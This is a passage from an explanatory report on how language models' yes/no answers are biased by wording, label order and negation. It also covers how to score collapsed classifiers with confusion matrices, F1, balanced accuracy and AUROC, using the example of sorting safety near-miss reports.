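- **The printed order.** Half of the prompts offer "yes" first and half offer "no" first. If the answer changes with the order, the position is affecting it.
- **The labels.** "A" and "B" replace "yes" and "no", and each letter stands for approval half of the time. A lean toward rejection that persists whichever letter carries it belongs to the verdict.

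The first two changes separate the bias due to an answer's position from the bias due to the word itself. On Huang's scale, 0 means no net bias toward either answer, and −1 means the model always answers "no".

| Model | Total pull | Due to "no" coming last | Due to the word "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.32 | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning first | −0.21 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
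| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.86 | −0.33 | −0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning first | −0.39 | −0.12 | −0.27 |

For GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models, the total was within 0.04 of zero. With "A" and "B" as labels, the bias toward the negative verdict was close to zero in all the Claude, GPT and Gemini models that took this test, although the estimate for Haiku was imprecise. The remaining bias, mainly in the Claude models, is therefore toward the word "no" and the last option rather than the negative verdict itself. Two small open-weight models behaved differently, and one of them, Nemotron 3 Nano, favoured the affirmative verdict even with arbitrary letters as labels.

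Huang tested newer models than Cheung and colleagues did, so the older models' bias may have had a different mix of causes. The two experiments also asked different closing questions. When Huang put the original question to Sonnet, the bias was only −0.12, and balancing the order changed it to +0.01 (95% interval −0.12 to +0.16). Order explains most of the effect there, but the interval is wide enough to allow for a modest preference for the word.

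These pulls matter most when the model is nearly undecided. Huang describes the probability of endorsing an action under two opposite framings as

p = σ((θ ± m) / s)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. θ is the model's view of the action on a scale from −1 to 1, estimated from ratings, m is the pull of the framing, and s sets how sharply the answer changes with the view. With values close to those for Sonnet's order effect, m = 0.13 and s = 0.16, an undecided model (θ = 0) endorses the action 69% of the time under one framing and 31% under the other. At θ = 0.8 the figures are 99.7% and 98.5%. On an unfamiliar task, where the content of a report may hardly affect the log-odds, a pull of the same size could decide nearly every answer.

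### Yes/no questions in six languages

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) reports 1.1 million replies from eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol. The models answered questions about up to 105 short moral stories in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. The questions came in opposite wordings, such as whether an act was wrong and whether it was right, so a model without a word preference would say "yes" exactly half the time.

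All 48 combinations of model and language scored below that. The average yes rate was about 39%, and model averages ranged from about 45% for the two GPT-6 models to 31% for Qwen3.8-27B. The lean toward no was stronger for acceptable acts than for clear violations.

This includes German, where Braun found no pattern. The two studies used different models, texts and comparisons. Braun compared yes/no answers with named options, and the models favored some of those options too, while Huang and colleagues compared yes/no questions with their opposites. Both experiments on moral questions tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It showed almost no bias on the dilemmas, but its average yes rate on the six-language stories was about 36%. A model's bias can evidently vary between sets of questions, so a published result is a poor guide to how the model will answer questions about maintenance reports.

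Huang and colleagues also tested negative questions, in which "yes" can be ambiguous. An English speaker who does not agree can answer "Do you not agree?" with either "yes" or "no". They interpreted each reply twice, once by its opening word under a fixed rule and once by the meaning of the whole sentence. The two interpretations conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones.

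The models' judgements had hardly changed, since their full sentences still ranked the stories in almost the same order, but the opening word was unreliable. In English, it had the meaning the rule expected in 99% of replies to "Don't you think...?" but in only 22% of replies to "Do you not agree...?" and similar questions. An engineer who asks "Does this report not describe a near miss?" and counts the replies that begin with "yes" may therefore be counting reports about light bulbs along with near misses.

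### Letters, statements and ratings

Replacing "yes" and "no" with letters removes a model's preference for one of those words but can leave its other preferences in place. In the same set of tests, Haiku's pull toward the last option was −0.57 with "A" and "B" and −0.39 with "yes" and "no". Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were also highly sensitive to small changes in arbitrary labels, such as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

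Letters work better when each one is attached to a full statement, such as "A: This report describes a near miss" and "B: This report does not describe a near miss". Huang and colleagues found smaller biases with this format than with yes/no questions, but on average the models still chose the second statement about 55% of the time and the statement containing the question's own term about 58% of the time. Reversing the order of the statements addresses only the first preference. Addressing the other requires another question that names the opposite term.

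Asking for a rating avoids the two-way choice. Lu and colleagues asked their models about 210 value statements and counted ratings above the midpoint as support. The models supported 74.5% of the statements by rating and 60.7% by "yes" or "no". For the headlines, the models rated 39.9% as positive but labelled only 24.6% positive when the answers were the letters K and L, so the word "no" cannot explain that gap. A model would not necessarily switch from one label to the other at the midpoint of a scale. But compared with human ratings of the same headlines, the models' ratings showed no systematic lean, while their two-way answers leaned negative.

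Ratings can collapse too. When Nemotron answered without reasoning, it rated nearly every dilemma close to the middle of the scale. Like the log-odds, a rating also needs a suitable cut-off. If near misses mostly get 4 out of 10, counting only ratings above 5 would leave them out.

### Reasoning before the answer

Letting the model reason first cut the total pull by about a third for Sonnet and by more than half for Haiku. It also made ratings more consistent. For the small Qwen model that Huang tested, the spread between ratings of the same dilemma under equivalent wordings fell from 0.40 to 0.18. But reasoning increased Nemotron's bias on two-way questions, so it does not reliably reduce bias.

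The extra cost of reasoning is usually modest for 1,000 short reports. The engineer should have the model end with its verdict in a fixed form that the script can find. The next test can measure whether reasoning helps on these reports.

### Asking each question in two opposite forms

The engineer can check whether the model is biased toward one answer word by asking about each report in two logically opposite forms and counting the contradictions. This doesn't require labelling any reports.

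For every report, exactly one of the two questions must have "yes" as its correct answer. "Is this a near miss?" and "Is this an accident?" don't work as a pair, because a changed light bulb is neither. Pairing the first question with "Does this report describe something other than a near miss?" also fails, because one report can describe both a near miss and a repair. It is safer to tell the model that every report goes into one of two files, "near miss" or "other", then ask in one version whether the report belongs in the "near miss" file and in the other version whether it belongs in the "other" file. Neither question contains a negation, and "yes" keeps its ordinary meaning, unlike in the swapped instructions of the earlier label test.

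Each question should go to the model in a separate conversation, so that the first answer can't influence the second. Both prompts for a report should list "yes" and "no" in the same order, with the order reversed for half of the reports. The table shows how three imaginary models might answer for four reports. Each cell gives the answer for the "near miss" file, then the answer for the "other" file.

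| Report | Correct | Always says "yes" | Leans toward "yes" | Always chooses "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crane hook falls beside a worker | yes, no | yes, yes | yes, no | no, yes |
| A forklift stops just short of a pedestrian | yes, no | yes, yes | yes, yes | no, yes |
| A worker cuts a hand on sheet metal | no, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes | no, yes |
| An electrician changes a light bulb | no, yes | yes, yes | no, yes | no, yes |
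| **Contradictions** | **0** | **4** | **2** | **0** |

The model that always says "yes" finds both near misses with the first question, so someone who checked only those two reports would think it was working. But it also answers "yes" to the second question every time, which puts every report in both files. The engineer can see that this is impossible without knowing the correct answers.

A model that answered by tossing a coin would contradict itself on about half of the reports, so a rate near 50% is already very bad. A quick summary is the sum of the two yes rates minus 100%, which equals the share of "yes, yes" pairs minus the share of "no, no" pairs. The two kinds of contradiction can cancel out in this figure, so the engineer should count them separately and exclude refusals from both counts. A random sample of 200 reports gives the contradiction rate to within about 7 percentage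 points.

Sending the same prompt several times doesn't show whether the answer depends on the wording. In Huang's experiment, most models gave the same answer every time for 82% to 92% of repeated yes/no prompts. Yet for 15% to 50% of the dilemmas, at least two equivalent forms of the question produced opposite majority answers.

As the last column of the table shows, the test can't detect a model that puts every report in the "other" file or one that consistently applies the wrong criterion, such as whether someone was hurt, because neither contradicts itself. The engineer can use the second question, like the label swap, to tell whether the original model repeats the word "no" or always chooses the same class. If it always chooses the same class, the engineer needs reports with known answers to find out how many near misses it has failed to identify.

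## Scoring the answers: precision, recall and accuracy when one label dominates

Suppose a safety officer has read all 1,000 reports and marked the 100 near misses, so the engineer can check each of the model's answers against the correct one. Most people summarize such a comparison in one or two percentages. Some of these can look good even when the model has collapsed, and the prevalence largely determines which ones.

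### The four counts

Every report falls into one cell of a table called the *confusion matrix*:

| | The model answers "yes" | The model answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Other report | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

The common scores all come from these four counts.

| Score | Formula | Meaning for the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all reports | Share of all answers that are correct |
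| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of "yes" answers that are near misses |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of near misses that get a "yes" |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | Share of other reports that get a "no" |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | A mean of precision and recall that stays close to the lower one |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | Average of the accuracy on near misses and on other reports |
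| Matthews correlation | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | Agreement between answers and correct labels, from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation |

Many papers give the false positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity. Precision, recall and F1 do not include true negatives. These three scores also change if "yes" stands for routine reports instead of near misses, even if the model sorts the reports in the same way, while accuracy, balanced accuracy and Matthews correlation stay the same.

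### What a model can score without reading the reports

Let p be the prevalence and N the number of reports. A model that always answers "yes" produces pN true positives, (1 − p)N false positives and nothing else. Its scores are therefore

precision = pN / N = p

recall = pN / pN = 1

F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

and its accuracy is also p.

A model that always answers "no" produces (1 − p)N true negatives and pN false negatives. Its accuracy is 1 − p and its recall is 0. Its precision is undefined because, with no "yes" answers, the formula divides zero by zero. F1 is 0 when written as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). Software often reports the undefined precision as 0, which may lead a reader to think that the model sometimes answered "yes" and was wrong every time.

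Both models have a balanced accuracy of 0.5, since each is right about all of one class and none of the other. The formula for Matthews correlation divides zero by zero in both cases, and the result is usually reported as 0.

A model could also ignore the reports and answer "yes" to a random share q of them. On average, its precision would still be about p and its recall q, so its F1 would be about 2pq / (p + q). This rises with q, so always answering "yes" gives the highest F1 a model can expect without reading the reports. That F1 is 2p / (1 + p), and a model's F1 score means little without this baseline. The baseline for accuracy is p or 1 − p, whichever is larger.

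The table applies these formulas to the engineer's 1,000 reports. It also includes two imaginary models whose answers vary. One outputs "yes" for nearly every report, and the other is the model described at the beginning, which leaned toward "yes" but found 90 of the near misses.

| Model | TP | FP | FN | TN | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Matthews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
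| Always "yes" | 100 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 100 | 900 | 0.90 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Nearly always "yes" | 99 | 855 | 1 | 45 | 0.14 | 0.104 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| Leans toward "yes" | 90 | 90 | 10 | 810 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The model that always answers "no" has the same accuracy as the one that finds 90 near misses. The model that nearly always answers "yes" has a recall of 0.99, which would look excellent on its own, but someone would have to read 954 reports to find the 99 near misses among them. Its 46 "no" answers include only one near miss, whereas 46 random reports would include four or five on average. This is weak evidence of some ability, because chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in 20.

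Collapse to "no" is especially easy to miss when positives are rare. In *Learning-based Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2024), ChatGPT had to say whether functions contained a security flaw. With no examples in the prompt, it called almost all of them clean. Its accuracy was 0.977, the highest of all the prompt designs, but its precision, recall and F1 were all 0 because it found none of the flawed functions. Calling every function clean would have scored at least as well on accuracy. Adding examples from the same code repository lowered accuracy to 0.932 but raised recall to 0.125.

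The same thing can happen with more than two answers. *Evaluating Prompts Across Multiple Choice Tasks In a Zero-Shot Setting* (2022) compared T0 with T5, the family of models from which T0 was built. T5 had higher accuracy on two tasks, but only because it heavily favoured some of the answers. T0 scored higher on both tasks when measured by *macro-F1*, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each answer.

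### F1 when half the answers are "yes"

Many test sets contain equal numbers of "yes" and "no" items. This balance makes accuracy easier to interpret, because always giving the same answer scores 0.50, but it raises the F1 of a model that always answers "yes" to 2 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67.

| Prevalence | Accuracy, always "no" | F1, always "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.18 |
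| 25% | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.95 |

POPE, a well-known test of models that process images, had this problem. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked models questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" They used six questions for each of 500 photographs, half of them naming an object that is present, and chose F1 as the main score. The table gives the results, in percent, for the version in which the absent objects often appear in other photographs.

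| Model | Yes rate | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModal-GPT | 100.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 66.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 98.6 | 50.6 | 50.3 | 99.3 | 66.8 |
| LLaVA | 97.4 | 52.4 | 51.3 | 99.8 | 67.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 64.1 | 68.3 | 64.3 | 82.4 | 72.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 62.6 | 81.4 | 75.1 | 93.9 | 83.5 |

MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every question, yet its F1 was only 5.5 points below that of MiniGPT-4, which could usually tell present objects from absent ones. Li and colleagues noticed the constant answers because they also reported the yes rate.

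They also asked LLaVA the questions in four wordings. Its F1 stayed between 66.7 and 68.7, which they cite as evidence that the test is stable. But a model that said "yes" to everything would score 66.7 with any wording, so the collapse may explain much of that stability.

Researchers still use POPE. *TGIF* (2026) reports the yes rate beside the other scores, while *Beyond Logits* (2026) names only accuracy, precision, recall and F1 as its measures. When a paper leaves the yes rate out, a reader who knows the prevalence can recover it:

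yes rate = recall × prevalence / precision

For LLaVA, this gives 0.998 × 0.5 / 0.5125, or 97.4%, which matches the table. By the same formula, precision equals prevalence whenever recall equals the yes rate, as it does on average for a model that ignores its input. Precision is higher than prevalence only if the model answers "yes" to a larger share of true "yes" items than of true "no" items.

That comparison helps interpret the results in *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026), which describes a system of several language models that look for security flaws. With no training examples, the system reached a recall of 82.7%, slightly higher than a version of GPT-3.5 trained on the task. Its precision was 48.8% and its F1 was 61.4%. If half of the functions were vulnerable, as in a set that pairs each flawed function with its repaired version, the system flagged safe functions slightly more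 often than vulnerable ones. The design accepts false alarms because missing a flaw is worse, but always answering "yes" would miss no flaws.

A model with a lower F1 than the constant model may still be useful. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) gave 13 models 400 pairs of flawed and repaired functions without the surrounding code. Most had an F1 between 0.5 and 0.6, below the 0.67 for always saying "yes", and an accuracy between 0.50 and 0.55. Tossing a coin would score about 0.50 on both, so the models were close to guessing, though not necessarily worse. The paper found that they did better when they could see the surrounding code.

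When prevalence is 100%, F1 and precision cannot expose a model that always answers yes. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) tested only vulnerable functions and explains that this makes precision 1.0 by construction and accuracy equal to recall. The engineer would have the same problem if they tested a model on only the 100 known near misses.

### A collapse with its confusion matrix

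Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report enough detail in *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* to work out the confusion matrix of a collapsed model. They asked the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B whether each of 2,740 Java code samples contained a vulnerability, without giving it any solved examples. The model had to answer "true" or "false" in a fixed format.

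| | "True" | "False" |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code | 1,415 | 0 |
| Safe code | 1,317 | 8 |

The model answered "true" for all but eight samples. Its recall was 1.000, its precision 0.518 and its F1 0.682. With 51.6% of the samples vulnerable, always answering "true" would have scored an F1 of 0.681.

Chen and colleagues then compared this with Qwen3-8B, which they also trained on examples in C and C++. In one test, they gave the trained model each Java sample's syntax tree, a structured description of the code, instead of the code itself. The balanced accuracy in the table follows from the recall and false positive rate they report.

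| Model | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no further training | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.682 | 0.503 |
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 0.830 | 0.763 | 0.653 | 0.534 |
| Qwen3-8B, about 3,100 training samples | 0.948 | 0.866 | 0.688 | 0.541 |
| Qwen3-8B, about 70,700 training samples | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.681 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B, about 3,100 training samples, tested on syntax trees | 0.723 | 0.583 | 0.637 | 0.570 |

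F1 ranks the fully collapsed Qwen model in the fourth row above the untrained one in the second, which at least recognised some safe code. The model in the last row has the lowest F1 but the highest balanced accuracy. None of these models is good, but F1 puts them in a misleading order. Chen and colleagues conclude that F1 is unreliable for this kind of test.

When given syntax trees made from Java and from Python, the untrained Qwen model flagged every vulnerable sample and 99.9% of the safe ones in both languages. Its F1 was 0.681 for Java but 0.550 for Python, because only 37.9% of the Python samples were vulnerable. A difference in F1 between two datasets can therefore come entirely from how common the positive label is in each.

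An overall yes rate can also hide collapse within parts of a dataset. Without further training, Qwen3-8B flagged about 80% of the Java samples overall, but it flagged all 251 in the command injection category and only three of the 67 in the insecure cookie category. All three were vulnerable, so its precision for insecure cookies was 1.0, but its recall was 0.08.

The engineer's model could behave the same way if it answered "yes" to every report about a crane and "no" to every report about electrical work. The overall yes rate would look reasonable. If near misses were more common in crane reports than in electrical ones, the balanced accuracy would be above 0.5, even though the model could not tell a crane near miss from a routine crane inspection. The engineer can detect this by making a separate confusion matrix for each type of report.

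Matthews correlation combines all four counts into one number, which is usually low for a model that gets high recall by flagging everything. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025), some versions of Code Llama tuned on the task reached a recall of up to 0.93, but their correlation was low because their false positive rate was so high.

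A model can lean strongly toward one answer and still score well. In *Benchmarking zero-shot stance detection with FlanT5-XXL*, Aiyappa, Senthilmani and colleagues (2024) used a large Flan-T5 model to identify the position tweet writers took on a topic. The model was biased toward positive answers but still matched or beat the best earlier results, including those of models trained for the task.

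### The worse of two accuracies

Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on "yes" items and the accuracy on "no" items, so a high score on one can partly hide a low score on the other. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* instead reports the lower of the two, which it calls the "floor". A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, and one that guesses yes or no with equal probability has a floor of about 0.5.

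The benchmark contains 14,320 yes/no prompts about words such as "probably", "might" and "must". One prompt states that Savir is probably going to be at the party and asks whether it is true that Savir might be there, and the correct answer is "yes". Another states only that Savir might be there and asks whether it is probable, and the correct answer is "no". Each question has a negated version, such as "Is it false that...?", which reverses the correct answer.

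Of the 29 models, only nine had a floor above 0.5. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion weights, shows why overall accuracy is not enough. It was right 54.8% of the time, which suggests a model that is a little better than guessing. Its accuracy on the four kinds of question was very uneven:

| | Plain question | Negated question |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion follows | 99.7% (correct answer "yes") | 16.0% (correct answer "no") |
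| The conclusion does not follow | 3.0% (correct answer "no") | 87.8% (correct answer "yes") |

The model answered "yes" to almost everything. The two "yes" cells average 93.8% and the two "no" cells average 9.5%, so the floor is 0.095.

The floor helps detect a preference for one answer, but it is a poor way to rank models by ability. Gemma 3 270M has a floor of 0.413, higher than the 0.287 of the much larger Granite 3.2 8B. But the average of Gemma's accuracy on "yes" items and on "no" items is 0.49, no better than guessing, while Granite's is 0.59. Granite leans heavily toward "no", but its answers depend more on the question than Gemma's do, so a different cut-off might improve them.

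#### How negated questions affect the floor

Negation explains part of the low scores, especially for the strongest models. Gemma 4 31B had the highest floor (the lower of a model's accuracies on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no"), at 0.675. It answered about 98% of plain questions correctly, whether the correct answer was "yes" or "no", but only 37.2% of negated questions whose correct answer was "yes". Claude Opus 4.7's floor was 0.570 on all questions and 0.870 on plain questions alone.

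Across the panel, negation is not the main cause. With only the plain questions, the number of models above 0.5 rose from nine to ten, and the most biased models still ranked lowest.

Across all models, accuracy was 52.3% when the question was negated with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% when it was negated with "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, while its yes rate rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. Sonnet may have treated "Is it not correct that...?" as a request for agreement. The same ambiguity made opening words unreliable in the six-language test.

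The researchers turned reasoning off wherever they could, set the GPT-oss models to their lowest reasoning level, and read the first word of each open-weight model's answer. The results therefore describe immediate answers, and models that reason first might do better. They counted unclear answers as wrong, which hardly affected most models. But DeepSeek-R1 7B gave unclear answers 61.5% of the time, so its overall accuracy of 20.2% mainly reflects a failure to answer clearly.

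### A correct total from wrong answers

Sometimes the engineer only wants to know how common near misses are. The yes rate then seems to be the important number, and checking it against the prevalence in a labelled sample looks like a sufficient test. The difference between the two is

yes rate − prevalence = (FP − FN) / N

so the yes rate is exactly right whenever the model makes as many false alarms as misses, however many of each there are.

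*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) reports a real case. The study tested three instruction-tuned models, each with 7 billion weights, on six tasks involving tweets, using four prompts. In a sample of 500 tweets, 43% were hate speech. With the plain prompt, Zephyr also labelled 43% as hate speech, but it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. That is 68 misses and 68 false alarms, which cancel out in the total. The table gives the counts for all three models, calculated from Kotte's error rates.

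| Model | TP | FP | FN | TN | Yes rate | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 147 | 68 | 68 | 217 | 43.0% | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Mistral | 204 | 172 | 11 | 113 | 75.2% | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 | 201 | 152 | 14 | 133 | 70.6% | 0.71 | 0.70 |

None of the three models collapsed. Zephyr has the highest balanced accuracy but the lowest F1, because the other two gain recall by flagging more tweets. A researcher who used Mistral would conclude that three quarters of the tweets were hateful. One who used Zephyr would report the right total but would often be wrong about which tweets were hateful, so comparing groups of users could still be badly misleading.

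Kotte describes Zephyr as reluctant to use harmful labels and Mistral and Qwen as too ready to use them. The evidence for this contrast is strongest within individual tasks. On offensive language, Zephyr missed 72.9% of offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3.1% of the others. But Mistral and Qwen also missed a larger share of offensive tweets than the share of inoffensive tweets they wrongly flagged, so Kotte's description of them does not fit every harmful label. The models differ in several aspects of their training, and Kotte does not claim to have found which one causes the errors.

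On a task with three possible answers, all the models underestimated the share of tweets that opposed abortion. The true share was 67.5% of 280 tweets, but Zephyr's estimate was 27.9%, and Mistral's and Qwen's were both 43.9%. Changing the prompt moved Mistral's estimate between 37.1% and 53.9%. Letting Mistral reason before answering gave the best result, but the same change made it miss slightly more hate speech. None of the four prompts fixed the errors across all models and tasks.

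### Using scores from a balanced sample

The earlier checks used 30 near misses and 30 other reports. Recall and specificity from such a sample should carry over to the full collection if the sampled reports are typical of their class. Accuracy, precision and F1 do not carry over, because near misses make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the collection.

The engineer can calculate the precision to expect from the other scores:

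precision = recall × p / [recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)]

A model that flags 27 of the 30 near misses and 3 of the 30 others has a precision of 0.90 on the sample. Its recall is 0.9 and its false positive rate is 0.1, so in the full collection, where 10% of items are near misses, its precision would be 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 0.50. A model with a recall of 0.99 and a false positive rate of 0.95 would have a precision of 0.51 on the balanced sample and 0.104 in the full collection.

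When near misses are rare, a small error in the false positive rate can change the precision estimate a lot. If that rate were actually 0.2 instead of 0.1, precision would be 0.33. With only 30 other reports in the sample, the engineer could not reliably tell those two rates apart, and should label more of those reports before promising a particular precision.

### What to report

Kotte recommends checking 50 to 100 labelled items from all classes before using a model on a whole collection, and treating the model and the prompt as parts of the measuring instrument. A reader can detect most of the problems described here if the results include at least the following:

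- The exact model version, prompt and label words, whether the model reasoned first, and how the script read its answers.
- How the engineer chose the test reports, how many belong to each class, and the estimated prevalence in the full collection.
- The four counts of the confusion matrix, with refusals and unreadable answers listed separately for near misses and other reports.
- The yes rate beside the prevalence in the same test set.
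- Recall and specificity with their margins of error. The lower of the two is the floor.
- Precision recalculated for the prevalence in the full collection, if the test set has a different one.
- The accuracy and F1 that always answering "yes" and always answering "no" would get on the same reports.
- Separate counts for any type of report, such as crane or electrical work, in which the yes rate is close to 0% or 100%.

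## Testing whether the model still tells the inputs apart

A confusion matrix records only the sign of each report's log-odds. When every answer is "yes", two of its four cells are empty, and it can't show whether the near misses scored higher than the other reports. The engineer has to compare the log-odds themselves to find out.

### A shared offset and a part that varies

The engineer can split the log-odds for any report x into two parts:

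log-odds(x) = b + s(x)

Here b is the shared offset, which is the average log-odds over all the reports, and s(x) is how far the log-odds for report x are above or below that average. The engineer's model might have an offset of −3. The falling hook, with log-odds of −0.7, then has an s(x) of +2.3, and the light bulb, with log-odds of −3.8, has an s(x) of −0.8. The model answers "yes" only when s(x) is greater than −b, which is 3 in this example. If no report has an s(x) above 3, every answer is "no".

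Part of the offset comes from the *label prior*, the model's preference for one label word before it takes the content of the input into account. The wording of the question and any examples in the prompt also contribute. The offset also depends on the reports, because a collection with more near misses may have a higher average, so it is not a pure measure of bias.

The varying part can also reflect irrelevant things, such as the length of a report. It contains a usable signal only if it tends to be higher for near misses than for other reports. The engineer got a thousand "no"s either because a large offset outweighs a usable signal, or because there is no usable signal and even a small offset decides every answer.

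Signal detection theory makes a similar split between *sensitivity*, the ability to tell two classes apart, and the *criterion*, the position of the cut-off. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this split to models deciding whether to call a software tool. On one benchmark, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had similar balanced accuracies (0.65 and 0.64), but Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

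Dong and colleagues also gave 44 open models yes/no questions about physical tools, such as whether it is wise to use a humidifier in a very dry room, and whether it is wise in a dangerously wet one. Twelve models could hardly tell the cases apart, yet their yes rates spanned almost the whole range from 0% to 100%.

### Ten scores in two arrangements

Suppose a model answers "yes" to ten reports, five of which are near misses. Its accuracy is 50%. The table gives two invented sets of log-odds that would produce this result.

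| | Near misses | Other reports | Average | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal swamped by the offset | 5.1, 4.6, 4.4, 3.9, 3.0 | 3.6, 3.1, 2.8, 2.4, 1.6 | 3.45 | 0.92 |
| No signal | 5.1, 3.9, 3.6, 2.8, 2.4 | 4.6, 4.4, 3.1, 3.0, 1.6 | 3.45 | 0.52 |

*AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen true "yes" item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true "no" item. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. To calculate it for the upper row, the engineer compares each of the five near misses with each of the five other reports, which makes 25 pairs. The four highest near misses outscore all five other reports, which gives 20 pairs. The near miss at 3.0 outscores only the reports at 2.8, 2.4 and 1.6, which adds three, so the AUROC is 23/25, or 0.92. (A tie would count as half.) Subtracting 3.45 from every score would leave all 25 comparisons unchanged, so the offset has no effect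 on AUROC.

The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which plots recall against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves down from above the highest score to below the lowest. In the upper row, recall reaches 0.8 while the false positive rate is still 0. The false positive rate then rises to 0.4 as the cut-off drops below the reports at 3.6 and 3.1, and the last near miss brings recall to 1. The area under the curve is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1, which is again 0.92. The printed answers correspond to a single point on the curve, where the cut-off is zero. For this model, recall and the false positive rate are both 1 there.

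An AUROC calculated from the printed answers alone is much less informative than one calculated from the probability of YES. *Auditing the Judge* shows that the AUROC of printed answers equals balanced accuracy, so it is always 0.5 for a model that gives every input the same answer. When Qwen2.5 judged solutions to school maths problems, its verdicts gave an AUROC of 0.582, while its probabilities of YES gave 0.873. *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026) uses the same approach for medical images, taking the probability of "yes" from the model's first token and moving the cut-off across the whole range.

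The lower row contains the same ten numbers, assigned to different reports. Near misses win only 13 of the 25 comparisons, about what chance would give. The yes rate, the average and the spread are identical in both rows, so telling the rows apart requires labelled reports. Still, *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that the spread of a model's scores on unlabelled data helped predict its AUROC, although the results differed between models. It advises users to check whether a model gives nearly the same score to everyone.

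Ten reports are too few for a firm conclusion, though an AUROC of 0.92 would be unusual by luck. Only four of the 252 ways to pick five of the ten scores as near misses give an AUROC at least that high. With the sample of 30 near misses and 30 other reports, a model with no signal would score between about 0.35 and 0.65 in 95% of samples. A result of 0.8 would show a signal, but the true value could be from about 0.69 to 0.91.

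AUROC is computed from pairs of reports, one from each class, so prevalence doesn't affect it. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) uses AUROC partly for this reason, on a set with 500 correct answers and 1,499 incorrect ones. But prevalence does affect how useful the ranking is. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width and the AUROC is 0.92, a cut-off that finds 80% of the near misses also flags about 13% of the other reports. When only 10% of all reports are near misses, about 41% of the flagged reports are near misses.

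### Collapsed models with a signal, without one and with a reversed one

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, describe a collapse very similar to the one in the upper row of the table. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed from them, with no solved examples. The conclusion was valid in 600 of the 1,200 trials, and in the other 600 a small edit, such as reversing a claim, had made it invalid. The model answered "YES" in all 1,200 trials. Listing the options in the other order changed none of its answers.

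The log-odds from the same trials had an AUROC of 0.89. Their offset was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so even the lowest scores were positive. Villuri and colleagues then varied the wording, label words and option order for five models from three families. Across 90 combinations with meaningful label words, accuracy fell steadily as the offset moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the ranking of the inputs changed much less.

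They also trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict the correct answer from a model's internal activations. The best probe for the 0.6B model had an AUROC of 0.96, so the activations contained a little information that was missing from the log-odds. In principle, a probe could succeed even when the log-odds are no better than chance. Villuri and colleagues call knowledge that only a probe can detect "concealed", because changing the cut-off would not recover it. Training a probe requires labelled data and access to the model's internals, so someone who uses a commercial model through its provider can't train one.

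In another of their tasks, the model was given a series of moves on a grid and asked whether an ant had ended at a certain position. With long paths, the AUROC was 0.54 for the log-odds and 0.58 for the probe, so there was essentially no signal to recover. With short paths, the figures were 0.59 and 0.70. The strength of the signal thus depends on the difficulty of the task, and a model that ranks inputs well on one task may rank them poorly on another.

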